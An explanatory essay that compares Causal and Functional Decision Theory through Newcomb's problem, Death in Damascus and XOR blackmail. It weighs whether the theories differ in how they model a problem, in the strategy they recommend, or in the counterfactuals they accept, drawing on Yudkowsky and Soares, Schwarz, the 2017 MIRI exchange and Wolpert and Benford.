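# Do Functional and Causal Decision Theory disagree about the model of a problem or about the winning strategy?

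## What do CDT and FDT tell an agent to do?

Causal Decision Theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act with the best expected effects. Functional Decision Theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed, tells the agent to choose whichever output of its own decision procedure would have the best expected results.

CDT and FDT recommend the same action in most everyday choices. They give opposite advice when someone has predicted the agent's choice and set the payoffs accordingly. People who know both theories well disagree about why. Some think the theories solve two different problems that share the same story, while others think they give different answers to the same problem.

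### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor studied the agent and forecast its choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she forecast one-boxing and left it empty if she forecast two-boxing. Nobody will touch the contents again. Her forecasts of this kind have been right 99% of the time. The agent knows all this and cares only about money.

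| | She forecast one box | She forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* imagines a friend who has looked inside the opaque box. Whatever she saw, she would advise the agent to take both, so the agent can follow her advice without hearing it. Yet nearly everyone who takes one box gets $1 million, while nearly everyone who takes both gets $1,000.

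### Expected utility and intervention

Both theories are versions of one idea, that an agent should maximise expected utility. The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o

In an example from Schwarz's textbook, a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. If she studies, passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8; if she does not, passing is worth 5 and failing −2. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. If she used the same probability of passing for both options, not studying would come out better whatever that probability was, because it is more fun whether she passes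 or fails.

An agent's choice therefore depends heavily on the "if" in P(o if a), which the theories define differently. Evidential Decision Theory (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the news that the agent has done a. An EDT agent takes one box because one-boxing is strong evidence that the box is full.

CDT needs a different reading, which is easiest to get from a causal graph. This has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Take the smoking lesion, an imaginary case in which smoking is harmless but a hidden lesion both makes people want to smoke and gives them cancer. Its graph has arrows from the lesion to smoking and to cancer. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99% of people with the lesion get cancer and 1% of people without it do. Suppose, for simplicity, that half the population has the lesion and that exactly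 those people smoke. Anyone who sees a stranger smoking should then put the stranger's risk of cancer at 99%.

An intervention sets a variable directly and removes the influence of its usual causes. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes this as replacing the equation that normally determines the variable with a constant. If an experimenter makes everybody smoke, the arrow from lesion to smoking is gone, but half the population still has the lesion, so the average cancer risk is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 50%. The risk is also 50% if she makes everybody abstain. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes observing that someone smokes, where P(cancer | smoke) is 0.99, from making them smoke, where P(cancer | do(smoke)) is 0.50.

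### The calculation under CDT

A CDT agent treats its own act as an intervention. In Yudkowsky and Soares's notation,

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E[ V | do(Act = a), Obs = x ]

P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for its causal graph, x for what it has observed and V for the value of the outcome; "argmax" picks the act with the highest expectation. Some older CDT formulas use no graphs. David Lewis's formula averages an act's utility over hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the main versions of CDT agree about Newcomb's problem.

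In the causal graph for that problem, the agent's predisposition has an arrow to its act and another to the prediction. The prediction has an arrow to the opaque box, and the act and the box together fix the payoff. Setting the act by hand cuts the arrow from predisposition to act and changes nothing upstream. Write q for the probability that the opaque box is full. Then

- one box is worth q × $1,000,000;
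- two boxes are worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever q is. The predictor's 99% record can affect what the agent believes about q, but q is the same for both options, so it doesn't change the difference between them.

### Subjunctive dependence and the calculation under FDT

FDT is based on the idea that cutting the arrow discards something the agent knows. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but somebody who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure the other does too, and if the sum had a different answer, both displays would be different. The outputs *subjunctively depend* on the same function. Ordinary causal dependence is one case of this relation, so a scribe who copies down what a calculator in Paris displays also subjunctively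 depends on that calculator. Coincidental similarity doesn't count as subjunctive dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would have left the Tokyo one pink.

On this account a good predictor is like a second calculator. She has worked out, in her head or on paper, what the agent's decision procedure returns when it faces the two boxes. Her work may contain mistakes, which loosen the tie without destroying it. The FDT agent therefore asks what would follow if its procedure returned a different answer, and lets everything that depends on that answer change along with it:

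FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E[ V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a) ]

The FDT inside the brackets is a node in the agent's own graph. It stands for whatever the procedure will return from these inputs, and the agent need not know its value beforehand. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, put the change in a slogan: "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." In other words FDT has a different decision node, the variable that the agent takes itself to set when it chooses. (FDT agents also handle observations differently, but in Newcomb's problem there is nothing relevant to observe.)

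For Newcomb's problem this node has an arrow to the act and another to the prediction. Setting it to "one box" makes the opaque box 99% likely to be full; setting it to "two boxes" makes it 1% likely to be full. So

- one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000;
- two boxes are worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

The FDT agent takes one box. It believes that if its procedure returns "two boxes", a competent predictor has very probably foreseen that, but it does not believe that its choice sends a signal into the past.

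The sums look like this side by side, with two sample values of q for the CDT agent:

| | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, if q = 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| CDT, if q = 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 |

A CDT agent has to use the same value of q for both options. FDT's row has the same figure for one-boxing as the CDT agent who is nearly sure that the box is full, and the same figure for two-boxing as the CDT agent who is nearly sure that it is empty. A CDT agent that understands its own reasoning will expect the predictor to have foreseen two-boxing, so it will set q at about 0.01. It will then agree exactly with the FDT agent about the value of two-boxing, but their values for one-boxing, which the CDT agent will not choose, will differ by $980,000.

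One argument for taking two boxes is that doing so is better in either column. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this assumes the point at issue. Comparing the options within a column holds the prediction fixed while the agent's decision varies, which they liken to imagining that a sound calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. If we instead hold fixed the link between prediction and decision, switching to two boxes makes the agent poorer. The reply shows that the argument depends on CDT's way of evaluating hypothetical choices, but it leaves open which way of evaluating them is right.

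FDT does not recommend one-boxing against every predictor with a good record. Levinstein and Soares describe a predictor who goes only by eye colour, in a world where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this also takes both boxes, because the prediction does not depend on the output of its decision procedure. Philosophers disagree about how many predictors make predictions that do depend on it. William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that FDT fails to one-box in most instances of Newcomb's problem.

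FDT also has a gap, which Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. A mathematical function that returns "one box" on some input does so necessarily, so an agent that asks what would follow from the other answer has to suppose something impossible. Nobody has a worked-out method for reasoning from such a supposition. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which grew out of his referee report on their paper, points out that in ordinary mathematics everything follows from a falsehood, including that the opaque box contains a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by requiring a graph of the logical dependencies as an input. It is easy to say what they want that graph to look like when a predictor reasons about the agent, but they have no general method for finding it.

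### Story, model, rule and strategy

The calculations above ran together several things that can vary separately.

One is the decision story, the description of the boxes in words. It is less definite than it sounds. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) lists thirteen conditions that a situation must meet to count as Newcomb's problem, and remarks that some of them seldom appear in print. For example, the agent must have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. The agent must know nothing about itself that gives it reason to revise the predictor's accuracy. Only the money from this one episode may matter. The predictor must also be equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take two, which "right 99% of the time" does not guarantee. If 99 people in 100 take both boxes and the predictor forecasts two boxes for everyone, she is right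 99% of the time but wrong about every one-boxer, so they all find their box empty.

A model removes such doubts by fixing the variables, how they depend on one another, the payoffs and what the agent knows. Models in this literature are often incomplete too. Sjölander complains that authors leave key concepts vague and claim that one theory outperforms another without defining performance. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their graphs describe the agent's picture of its situation, which they assume to be accurate. The same situation might therefore have more than one model, if two accurate pictures of it can show different kinds of dependence.

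As their formulas show, CDT and FDT each take a model and return an act, but the worked example gives them different models. The CDT agent's graph has a node for its predisposition, where the FDT agent's graph has a node for the output of its decision function. Because both the rule and the model change, we can't tell from the $990,000 and the $11,000 alone which change caused the difference. Yudkowsky and Soares say the theories differ both in how the agent should represent the world and in how it should build hypothetical cases from that representation. Whether the two rules would still differ if given the same graph is a separate question.

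A decision problem can be described without assuming a decision rule. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) defines a problem partly by a dependence function, which takes the agent's policy and returns the policies of everyone who depends on it, such as predictors and copies. For an exact copy, the function returns the same policy. The description of the problem therefore includes the dependence between agent and predictor, but leaves it to the decision rule to determine how the agent should reason about it.

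Finally, a strategy is a full plan for every situation the agent could face. In Newcomb's problem, the agent sees nothing useful before it chooses, so its only strategies are its two acts. If the opaque box were made of glass, the agent would have four strategies, including "take one box if the glass box is full and both if it is empty". Yudkowsky and Soares mention that the agent compares whole strategies in their preferred version of FDT, though this makes no difference for the cases in their paper.

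### Three views of the disagreement

With these distinctions in hand, the rival accounts of the dispute are easier to state.

The modelling view is that CDT and FDT differ only in how they formalise a decision story. Two boxes are better if the decision node is the act, one box is better if it is the decision procedure, and each calculation is correct for its own model. If this is right, both sides should compute the same answer once the story is fully specified, and could then argue only about whether the model fits the story. An anonymous correspondent put roughly this view to Soares in an exchange published as MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), and Soares disagreed. Neal's position is similar. He thinks that CDT gives the right answer in every concrete version of the problem, which is two boxes if the predictor relies on statistical patterns among people,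 and one box if she simulates the agent's thoughts so well that the agent cannot tell whether it is the simulation.

On the strategy view, even if both agents shared a complete model of the problem, the CDT agent would still take two boxes and the FDT agent one. More detail would only make the conflict clearer, because neither side could blame it on a misreading of the story. But this view requires a model that both sides accept as a description of the same problem, and the differing graphs above show that such a model is not easy to find.

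On the counterfactual view, defenders of CDT and FDT disagree about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. They accept the same facts about the predictor's record, her method and the absence of any signal from the choice back to the box. Suppose an agent takes both boxes and finds only $1,000. A defender of CDT says that it would have got nothing by taking only the opaque box, because that box was empty, while a defender of FDT says that it would very probably have got a million, because the predictor would have foreseen the different choice. If this view is right, no further facts will settle the disagreement, but the two sides will agree once the problem also specifies what would follow from each option, because they will then be maximising over the same figures.

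Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this last view when they write that causal and functional theorists disagree "only about which counterfactuals to consider". Schwarz doubts that the two sides are answering the same question. If the box in front of the agent is empty, then on the natural reading of the English, the agent would get an empty box if they took it alone, and he sees no reason for a defender of FDT to deny this. He thinks FDT should be stated in terms of a different counterfactual, about what would be the case if FDT recommended one-boxing. Each side could then accept all of the other's counterfactuals and still disagree about which ones should guide the choice.

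The three predictions also depend on what counts as a full specification of the problem. If it includes only physical facts and frequencies, the strategy and counterfactual views predict continued disagreement, and only the modelling view predicts agreement. If it also includes what would follow from each option, the counterfactual view predicts agreement too. A defender of the strategy view has to say whether a CDT agent could accept such a specification, in which the contents of the box vary with a choice that does not cause them, and remain a CDT agent.

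## Is FDT only a better way to write down the problem?

An anonymous reader of *Cheating Death in Damascus* put the modelling view to Soares. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, published the exchange in April 2017. The reader admired the paper but doubted that it contained a new decision rule. They defended mainstream Bayesian game theory, in which each player has probabilities for what the others will do and chooses a best response, the option with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs.

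### The commenter's argument

The commenter's case for the modelling view has four premises.

1. Stories about predictors leave out details that affect the answer.
2. Game theorists have sound methods for finding the best choice in a precisely stated problem, but they rarely deal with highly accurate predictors and have no agreed way of formalising them.
3. FDT provides a way: the modeller treats the output of the agent's algorithm, and not its act, as the thing that the agent sets.
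4. Once the problem has a precise and non-contradictory statement, the standard methods give the right answer.

If all this is true, FDT is a technique for writing problems down, and nobody's decision rule was wrong. The commenter added that CDT represents game theory poorly. In their view, CDT is one of several possible responses to cases that game theorists don't normally consider.

Soares disagreed about game theory. Game theorists assume that the players' rationality is common knowledge, and he thinks that on close inspection this means common knowledge that everyone uses CDT. If the players know instead that everyone uses FDT, some results change, including the standard advice to defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Soares and Fallenstein similarly describe CDT as the theory that statisticians, economists and game theorists use under the name "potential outcomes". The commenter's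 argument has a gap either way. If the standard methods are CDT, they already include a view about what depends on the agent's choice. If they are not, the commenter still has to say how a game theorist would evaluate an option when somebody has predicted the agent's choice.

The first premise is largely right, and Levinstein and Soares give an example themselves. In Murder Lesion, a case from the philosopher James Joyce, an agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Hitting him is worth 10, missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. One in five people has a brain lesion that makes them bolder but also makes their hands shake. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss, while one in ten people without it shoot, and they always hit.

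This description is enough for a CDT agent to start calculating, but not for an FDT agent. The FDT formula returns the same output from the same inputs whether or not the person using it has a lesion, so the description must also specify how the lesion affects whether the person shoots. In the version Levinstein and Soares work through, everyone has some wiring that overrides the formula with probability y, and the lesion affects which kind of wiring a person is likely to have. Among the people whom the formula controls, 20% have the lesion, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 to them. The expected gain is therefore 2 × (1 − y), and the FDT agent shoots. Levinstein and Soares grant that filling in the details differently produces different problems with different correct answers.

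The commenter is therefore right that a more exact story can change the answer. But a CDT agent may regard this story as already complete, so what counts as complete depends partly on the decision rule. This is a difficulty for the fourth premise, which assumes that we can finish describing the problem before we consider how to solve it.

### Death in Damascus

Much of the exchange was about Death in Damascus, a problem popularized by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo, but Death had expected to find him there and comes to his door.

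In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the agent values her life at $1,000 and can either stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death predicted yesterday which city she would be in, and he must go there. She knows that his predictions are never wrong. She dies if they are in the same city.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999 | −$1 |

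An FDT agent assumes that if her procedure returned a different answer, Death would have predicted that answer. She therefore compares $0 for staying with −$1 for fleeing, and stays.

A CDT agent has more trouble. Let p be her probability that she will stay. Since Death is never wrong, p is also her probability that he is in Damascus. When she imagines changing her act, she leaves this probability alone, so

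- staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − p);
- fleeing is worth $1,000 × p − $1.

If she starts out 90% confident that she will stay, staying is worth $100 and fleeing is worth $899, so she decides to flee. But now she expects to be in Aleppo, so she expects Death to be there too, and staying looks better. If she changes her mind again, fleeing looks better again. Soares told the commenter that a machine built to follow the plain CDT formula would either loop forever or crash.

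Joyce and the philosopher Frank Arntzenius have each proposed a repair in which the agent treats every calculation as evidence about what she will do, and adjusts her beliefs gradually until they stop changing. This happens when the two options are worth the same, at 1,000 × (1 − p) = 1,000 × p − 1, or p = 0.5005, where p is her probability of staying. Joyce holds that she may then do either. Arntzenius thinks that CDT tells her only what to believe at this point, not which act is rational. If she can decide by tossing a weighted mental coin, she will stay with probability 0.5005 and flee with probability 0.4995, but Death also foresees the result of the toss.

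At this equilibrium she values each option at $499.50. But she knows that she is certain to die and will waste a dollar nearly half the time, so she actually expects to lose about 50 cents.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a variant in which this mismatch harms her more. Travel is free, and for $1 she can buy a truly random coin whose result Death can't foresee. Letting the coin choose the city gives her an even chance of survival, while she will certainly die if she doesn't buy it. A CDT agent of Joyce's or Arntzenius's kind values the coin at $499 and the better of her other options at $500 or more, so she keeps her dollar. More detail about Death would not help her, because she already knows how each option will turn out. Levinstein and Soares allow that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin.

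The commenter thought this was unfair to the CDT agent, who would surely notice that she could not escape. He or she suggested that perhaps the agent's calculation should return an error, because the problem violates one of its assumptions. Soares agreed that the agent knows she can't escape. But to act on that knowledge, she would have to let Death's location vary with her decision, and the CDT formula doesn't allow this because her decision doesn't cause Death's location. He concluded that the feeling that she ought to notice is an argument for FDT.

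### What is a best response?

The commenter's more precise complaint was that Death in Damascus conflicts with the usual assumptions of game theory. Game theorists usually assume that players have correct expectations, including about their own behaviour, and choose best responses to them. The commenter argued that in Death in Damascus at least one of three things must be true: Death sometimes misses the CDT agent, the agent is wrong about what she will do, or she can't choose the best response to her beliefs. The commenter concluded that the story excludes rational players, so it is unfair to say that game theorists would recommend anything in it.

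Soares's main reply was that this uses CDT's notion of a best response. To find the best response to beliefs, we need to know the available options and what would follow from each. If Death would have been elsewhere had the agent decided differently, staying is the best response to the belief that Death will be wherever she is. She can then have correct beliefs, respond to them as well as possible and still face an infallible Death.

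Another case from *Cheating Death in Damascus* shows how much the two notions can differ. The agent can now go to Aleppo for free, stay in Damascus for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her.

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
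| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

A CDT agent compares the payoffs within each column. Olympus is the worst option in every column, so climbing is never her best response, whatever she believes about Death's location. An FDT agent considers only the cells in which Death has predicted correctly. Those are worth $500 for Olympus and $0 for each of the other two options, so she climbs. Neither agent needs to find an equilibrium, so the repairs by Joyce and Arntzenius make no difference.

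Soares's reply refutes the fourth premise as the commenter stated it. We can write down the payoffs, Death's accuracy, the date of his prediction and everything the agent knows, but these don't determine a best response until we also specify what would happen if the agent chose each option.

The commenter could accept this and say that a precise statement of the problem includes what would follow from each option. Soares gave no example in which the two sides would still choose differently once that was specified. His reply therefore shifts the dispute to the counterfactual view and does not prove the strategy view.

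Yudkowsky and Soares seem content with that position. They cite Joyce, who holds that expected utility theorists all value prospects in the same way and disagree only about the "epistemic perspective" from which to evaluate acts. Joyce proved that an agent whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions will maximise expected utility, but his proof doesn't settle how she should think about the acts she might perform. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT differs from CDT only in its answer to that question.

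Schwarz points out that if they are right, FDT is a special case of CDT. Several of the philosophers who developed CDT, including Gibbard, Harper and Joyce, define the value of an act by what would happen if the agent chose it. Someone who accepts that definition but has unusual beliefs about what would happen uses the same rule as these philosophers but disagrees with them about counterfactuals.

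Schwarz doesn't think FDT really fits this description, because FDT agents sometimes evaluate an act by considering situations in which they don't perform it. Suppose a blackmailer targets only people she predicts will pay. An FDT agent who receives her demand refuses, because people who refuse rarely get such demands. Refusing looks attractive because of a scenario with no blackmail, in which the agent has nothing to refuse. But it makes no sense to say that this scenario is what would happen if the agent refused. For similar reasons, Schwarz doubts that Joyce's proof carries over to FDT. If he is right, the two sides use different counterfactuals and need not disagree about any of them.

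### Are these problems contradictory?

The commenter's second objection was that many problems with perfect predictors are self-contradictory. If such a situation can't arise, it doesn't matter what CDT agents would do in it.

Whether Death predicts perfectly matters little. Suppose Death is right 99% of the time, so that every outcome is possible. An FDT agent then values staying at $10 and fleeing at $9. A CDT agent who is sure she will stay values staying at $10 and fleeing at $989, so she changes her mind just as before.

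Mutual prediction also poses a technical difficulty, because each agent has to model the other's model of itself. Soares illustrated this with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. He and his colleagues handle such games with "reflective oracles", devices that programs can consult about each other's behaviour without falling into a regress. Stable beliefs always exist in this setting, and in classical games they correspond to the equilibria of standard game theory. This gives the commenter some support, because a precise model of mutual prediction did lead back to standard game theory. However, the agents in the model followed CDT, partly because the researchers had no general algorithm for FDT's counterfactuals.

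His more surprising answer was that the same problem statement can be consistent for one agent and inconsistent for another. In his example, an agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike its brain and make it do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, after which it will need a $1,000 hospital visit. The problem statement also includes the condition that the agent knows it takes the $100 if and only if the ray hits.

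An EDT agent that expects to take the $1 unless the ray hits reasons that taking the $100 would mean the ray had hit, for a net loss of $900. It therefore takes the $1 unless the ray does hit and makes it take the $100, so its expectation is correct. The opposite expectation would also have been self-fulfilling. An EDT agent that expected to take the $100 unless the ray hit would associate the $1 with a loss of $999, and would take the $100.

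Taking the $100 doesn't make a ray more likely, so a CDT agent takes it regardless of what anyone has said about the agent. An FDT agent does the same. The statement is false of both, and neither agent could be in the situation it describes. Soares counts this in their favour because he thinks the purpose of a decision procedure is to make bad outcomes inconsistent with how the agent works.

This example separates FDT and CDT from EDT but not from each other. It also relies on an odd stipulation about what the agent will do. The commenter could fairly reply that a careful modeller would have left that out.

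### XOR blackmail

XOR blackmail, named after the logician's term for "exactly one of the two", has no such stipulation. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cause $1,000,000 of damage. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and the homeowner will pay, or there are termites and she will refuse. The homeowner has just received the letter, which explains all this.

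There seem to be four possible worlds, since the house may or may not have termites and the homeowner may or may not get a letter. If the predictor never errs, the homeowner's policy for responding to letters rules out two of them.

| Her response to a letter | If there are termites | If there are no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000 |
| Refuse | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |

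The commenter found this paradoxical. Once the letter has arrived, paying implies that there are no termites, so the homeowner seems able to get rid of them by paying. Paying would be the best strategy for someone holding the letter, even though the best strategy at the outset would be never to pay.

Soares denied the second part. The homeowner has no control over the termites, and her response to letters affects only which houses a letter reaches. If the chance of termites is t, someone who pays has an expected loss of $1,000,000 × t + $1,000 × (1 − t), and someone who refuses has an expected loss of $1,000,000 × t. With a 10% chance of termites, these come to $100,900 and $100,000. The extra $900 buys only an arrangement in which letters are good news. (The sum in *Cheating Death in Damascus* is slightly different, because it charges the payer $1,000 even in the world with termites, where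 no letter would reach her. Refusing is better on either reckoning.)

An EDT agent pays, because paying is evidence that it doesn't have termites. This doesn't require a perfect predictor either. Soares guessed that an accuracy of 51% could be enough, and a simple case supports his guess. Suppose half of all houses have termites. Among people who receive a letter, 49% of those who pay and 51% of those who refuse will have termites. An EDT agent expects to lose $491,000 by paying and $510,000 by refusing, so it pays. The temptation that troubled the commenter therefore remains even when all four worlds are possible.

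CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose each has termites and a letter. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the CDT agent thinks the letter would still have come and the house would still have been infested, so paying would have cost another $1,000. That belief implies that an infallible predictor would have made a mistake. The FDT agent thinks the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter. The two agents accept the same facts and do the same thing, so at least here they disagree only about counterfactuals.

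FDT's counterfactual also has the feature that Schwarz objects to. To decide whether to pay in response to the letter in her hand, the homeowner imagines, for the case with termites, a world where she has no letter. Soares accepts this. On his account, she should not reason from the letter's arrival, because she doesn't yet know whether her situation is consistent. The predictor has to consider what the owner of a house without termites would do with a letter before deciding whether to send one. If she would refuse to pay, it would be contradictory for her to get the letter in that case, so she never receives it.

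### Can the model come before the agent?

All three views of the dispute depend on comparing what a CDT agent and an FDT agent would do in the same model. That comparison is not always possible if a problem statement can be true of one agent and false of another.

The cosmic-ray example suggests how to rescue it. Any agent could face the two banknotes, the rare ray and the hospital bill if we dropped the claim about when the agent takes the $100. Likewise, the rule for sending letters in XOR blackmail applies both to people who pay and to people who refuse. But if the predictor is perfect, "she has no termites and has received the letter" can be true only of someone who pays. A model that is fair to every agent should therefore fix the rules of the environment, including how the predictor responds to each possible way of choosing, and leave the agent's way of choosing unspecified. What the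 agent does, and in some cases what it sees, then follows from the rules and how the agent chooses. Such a model can include the predictor's dependence on the agent as a dependence function.

Filling in the blank still requires care, because it usually appears in more than one place. When Yudkowsky and Soares give the same probabilities for Newcomb's problem to an EDT agent and a CDT agent, the variable for the predictor stands for someone who has studied the EDT agent in one case and the CDT agent in the other. The two agents face "the same problem" in the sense that it depends in the same way on whoever is choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares admit in a footnote that they know of no general method for translating a problem from one agent to another. For example, suppose a game punishes anyone who acts in the same way as a particular copy of an FDT agent. The FDT agent always loses, while a CDT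 agent might win. It seems fairer to make the CDT agent play against a copy of itself.

An agent might also never finish updating her beliefs, in which case the plain CDT formula gives no answer in Death in Damascus. But she still ends up in one city or the other. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine her calculating in Damascus when Death arrives the next morning. Because she stayed there by default, she kept her dollar, so on average she does about 50 cents better than an agent who finds Joyce's equilibrium.

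There is a more basic limit on how complete a model can be. If the world is deterministic, a full description of it includes the agent and is consistent with only one of the agent's options, which leaves nothing to decide. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the same difficulty for any agent that is part of its own environment. Such an agent takes only one action, so it is unclear what it means for it to choose that action as better than the others. To represent a choice, the modeller has to remove something about the agent and say what the world would be like if the agent took options that it will not take.

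Soares made this point in defence of CDT as well as FDT. Any deterministic procedure that compares options has to imagine things that won't happen, so an objection to CDT has to show that its agents imagine the wrong impossibility, not just that they imagine something impossible, such as escaping an infallible Death. This is a serious problem for the modelling view. Its defenders expect CDT and FDT to agree once the problem is fully specified, but the specification has to be incomplete, and the two theories disagree about exactly how the modeller should fill in the options not taken.

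The commenter's position shifted in response. At first they expected game theorists to reach the right answer once the problem was stated precisely, with the algorithm as the thing to intervene on. Near the end of the exchange they granted that FDT is the best algorithm ex ante, but added that an agent who cares only about its own future should, once it learns its situation, do whatever is best given that information, "as per CDT". They still recommended the CDT act even though they had a precise account of which algorithm does best in which environment. Soares answered that an agent who can commit itself in advance should commit to behaving as FDT requires. This doesn't settle what an uncommitted agent should do.

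A defender of the modelling view can still say that choosing an algorithm ex ante and choosing an act ex post are different games, with different moves available at different times. On that reading, the commenter was consistent and gave the right answer for each game.

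## Does Newcomb's story describe one game or two?

Wolpert and Benford (2010) gave a more exact version of the modelling view in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, seven years before Yudkowsky and Soares proposed FDT. They argued that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games, that each side plays its own game correctly, and that the paradox arises because the story seems to describe both games at once. Their argument concerns one-boxing and two-boxing in general rather than FDT.

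### Two factorisations

Wolpert and Benford use two variables. The agent's choice is y and the predictor's forecast is g, and each can be "one box" or "two boxes". A joint distribution P(y, g) gives the probability of each of the four combinations. The rules of probability let us split it into factors in two ways:

- P(y, g) = P(y) × P(g | y)
- P(y, g) = P(g) × P(y | g)

P(g | y) is the probability of a forecast given the choice, and P(y | g) is the probability of a choice given the forecast. In their version of game theory, each player sets one factor, and the two factors determine the joint distribution. They imagine two reasoners, Fearful and Realist, who disagree about which factor each player sets.

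Fearful takes one box. Fearful interprets an accurate predictor as one who sets P(g | y), so the agent sets only P(y) and can't change how often the predictor is right.

Realist takes two boxes. The predictor makes her forecast g first, and the agent doesn't know it when making its choice y. Realist therefore thinks the agent can choose with whatever probabilities it likes, and that these will be the same for every forecast. In symbols, the agent sets P(y | g) = h(y), and the predictor sets only P(g).

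To find the best strategy in each game, write s for the probability that the agent takes two boxes. Write α for the predictor's accuracy, and assume that she is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take two. In Fearful's game the expected payoff is

(1 − s) × [α × $1,000,000] + s × [α × $1,000 + (1 − α) × $1,001,000]

If the predictor is perfect, α is 1 and the bracketed terms equal $1,000,000 and $1,000, so the agent should set s to 0 and take one box. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the terms equal $990,000 and $11,000, the figures the FDT agent uses.

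In Realist's game, let q be the probability that she forecast one box and filled the opaque box. The expected payoff simplifies to

q × $1,000,000 + s × $1,000

The agent cannot change q, so it should set s to 1 and take two boxes. This is the CDT agent's calculation.

Nozick presented the problem as a conflict between maximising expected utility and following dominance, the principle that recommends an option if it is better than the alternatives whatever the other player does. Wolpert and Benford think there is no conflict. Like Fearful, Realist maximises expected utility, but in a game where this gives the same answer as dominance. In Fearful's game, the dominance argument fails because changing the agent's choice also changes the probability that the box is full.

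They also consider an agent who can choose which game to play. Against a perfect predictor, one-boxing in Fearful's game is worth $1,000,000, and two-boxing in Realist's game is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The agent should therefore choose Realist's game only if q is above 0.999.

### Why nobody can play both games

Suppose we try to combine the two readings. The predictor sets P(g | y) so that she is right 99% of the time about each kind of person, as Fearful assumes. The agent chooses independently of her forecast, as Realist assumes, and takes two boxes with probability 3/4. If 10,000 such people play, the predictor's accuracy gives these numbers:

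| | Took two boxes | Took one box | Share who took two |
|---|---|---|---|
| She forecast two boxes | 7,425 | 25 | 99.7% |
| She forecast one box | 75 | 2,475 | 2.9% |
| Everyone | 7,500 | 2,500 | 75% |

If the choices were independent of the forecasts, the share who took two boxes would be 75% in every row. It is far from 75% in the first two rows, so we must drop one of the assumptions.

Wolpert and Benford prove that this happens for any accuracy above 1/2, unless the agent's choice is certain. Their proof, slightly rearranged, goes as follows.

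1. The probability of taking two boxes after a forecast of two is αs, and after a forecast of one it is (1 − α)s. The probability of taking one box after a forecast of two is (1 − α)(1 − s), and after a forecast of one it is α(1 − s).
2. If the choice is independent of the forecast, the ratio of two-boxers to one-boxers is the same after either forecast. Multiplying crosswise gives αs × α(1 − s) = (1 − α)s × (1 − α)(1 − s).
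3. Moving everything to one side gives (2α − 1) × s × (1 − s) = 0.
4. Since α is above 1/2, the first factor is positive. So s must be 0 or 1.

Realist claimed that the agent could choose any s. Against an accurate predictor, the agent can choose s independently of the forecast only if it is certain to take one box or certain to take two.

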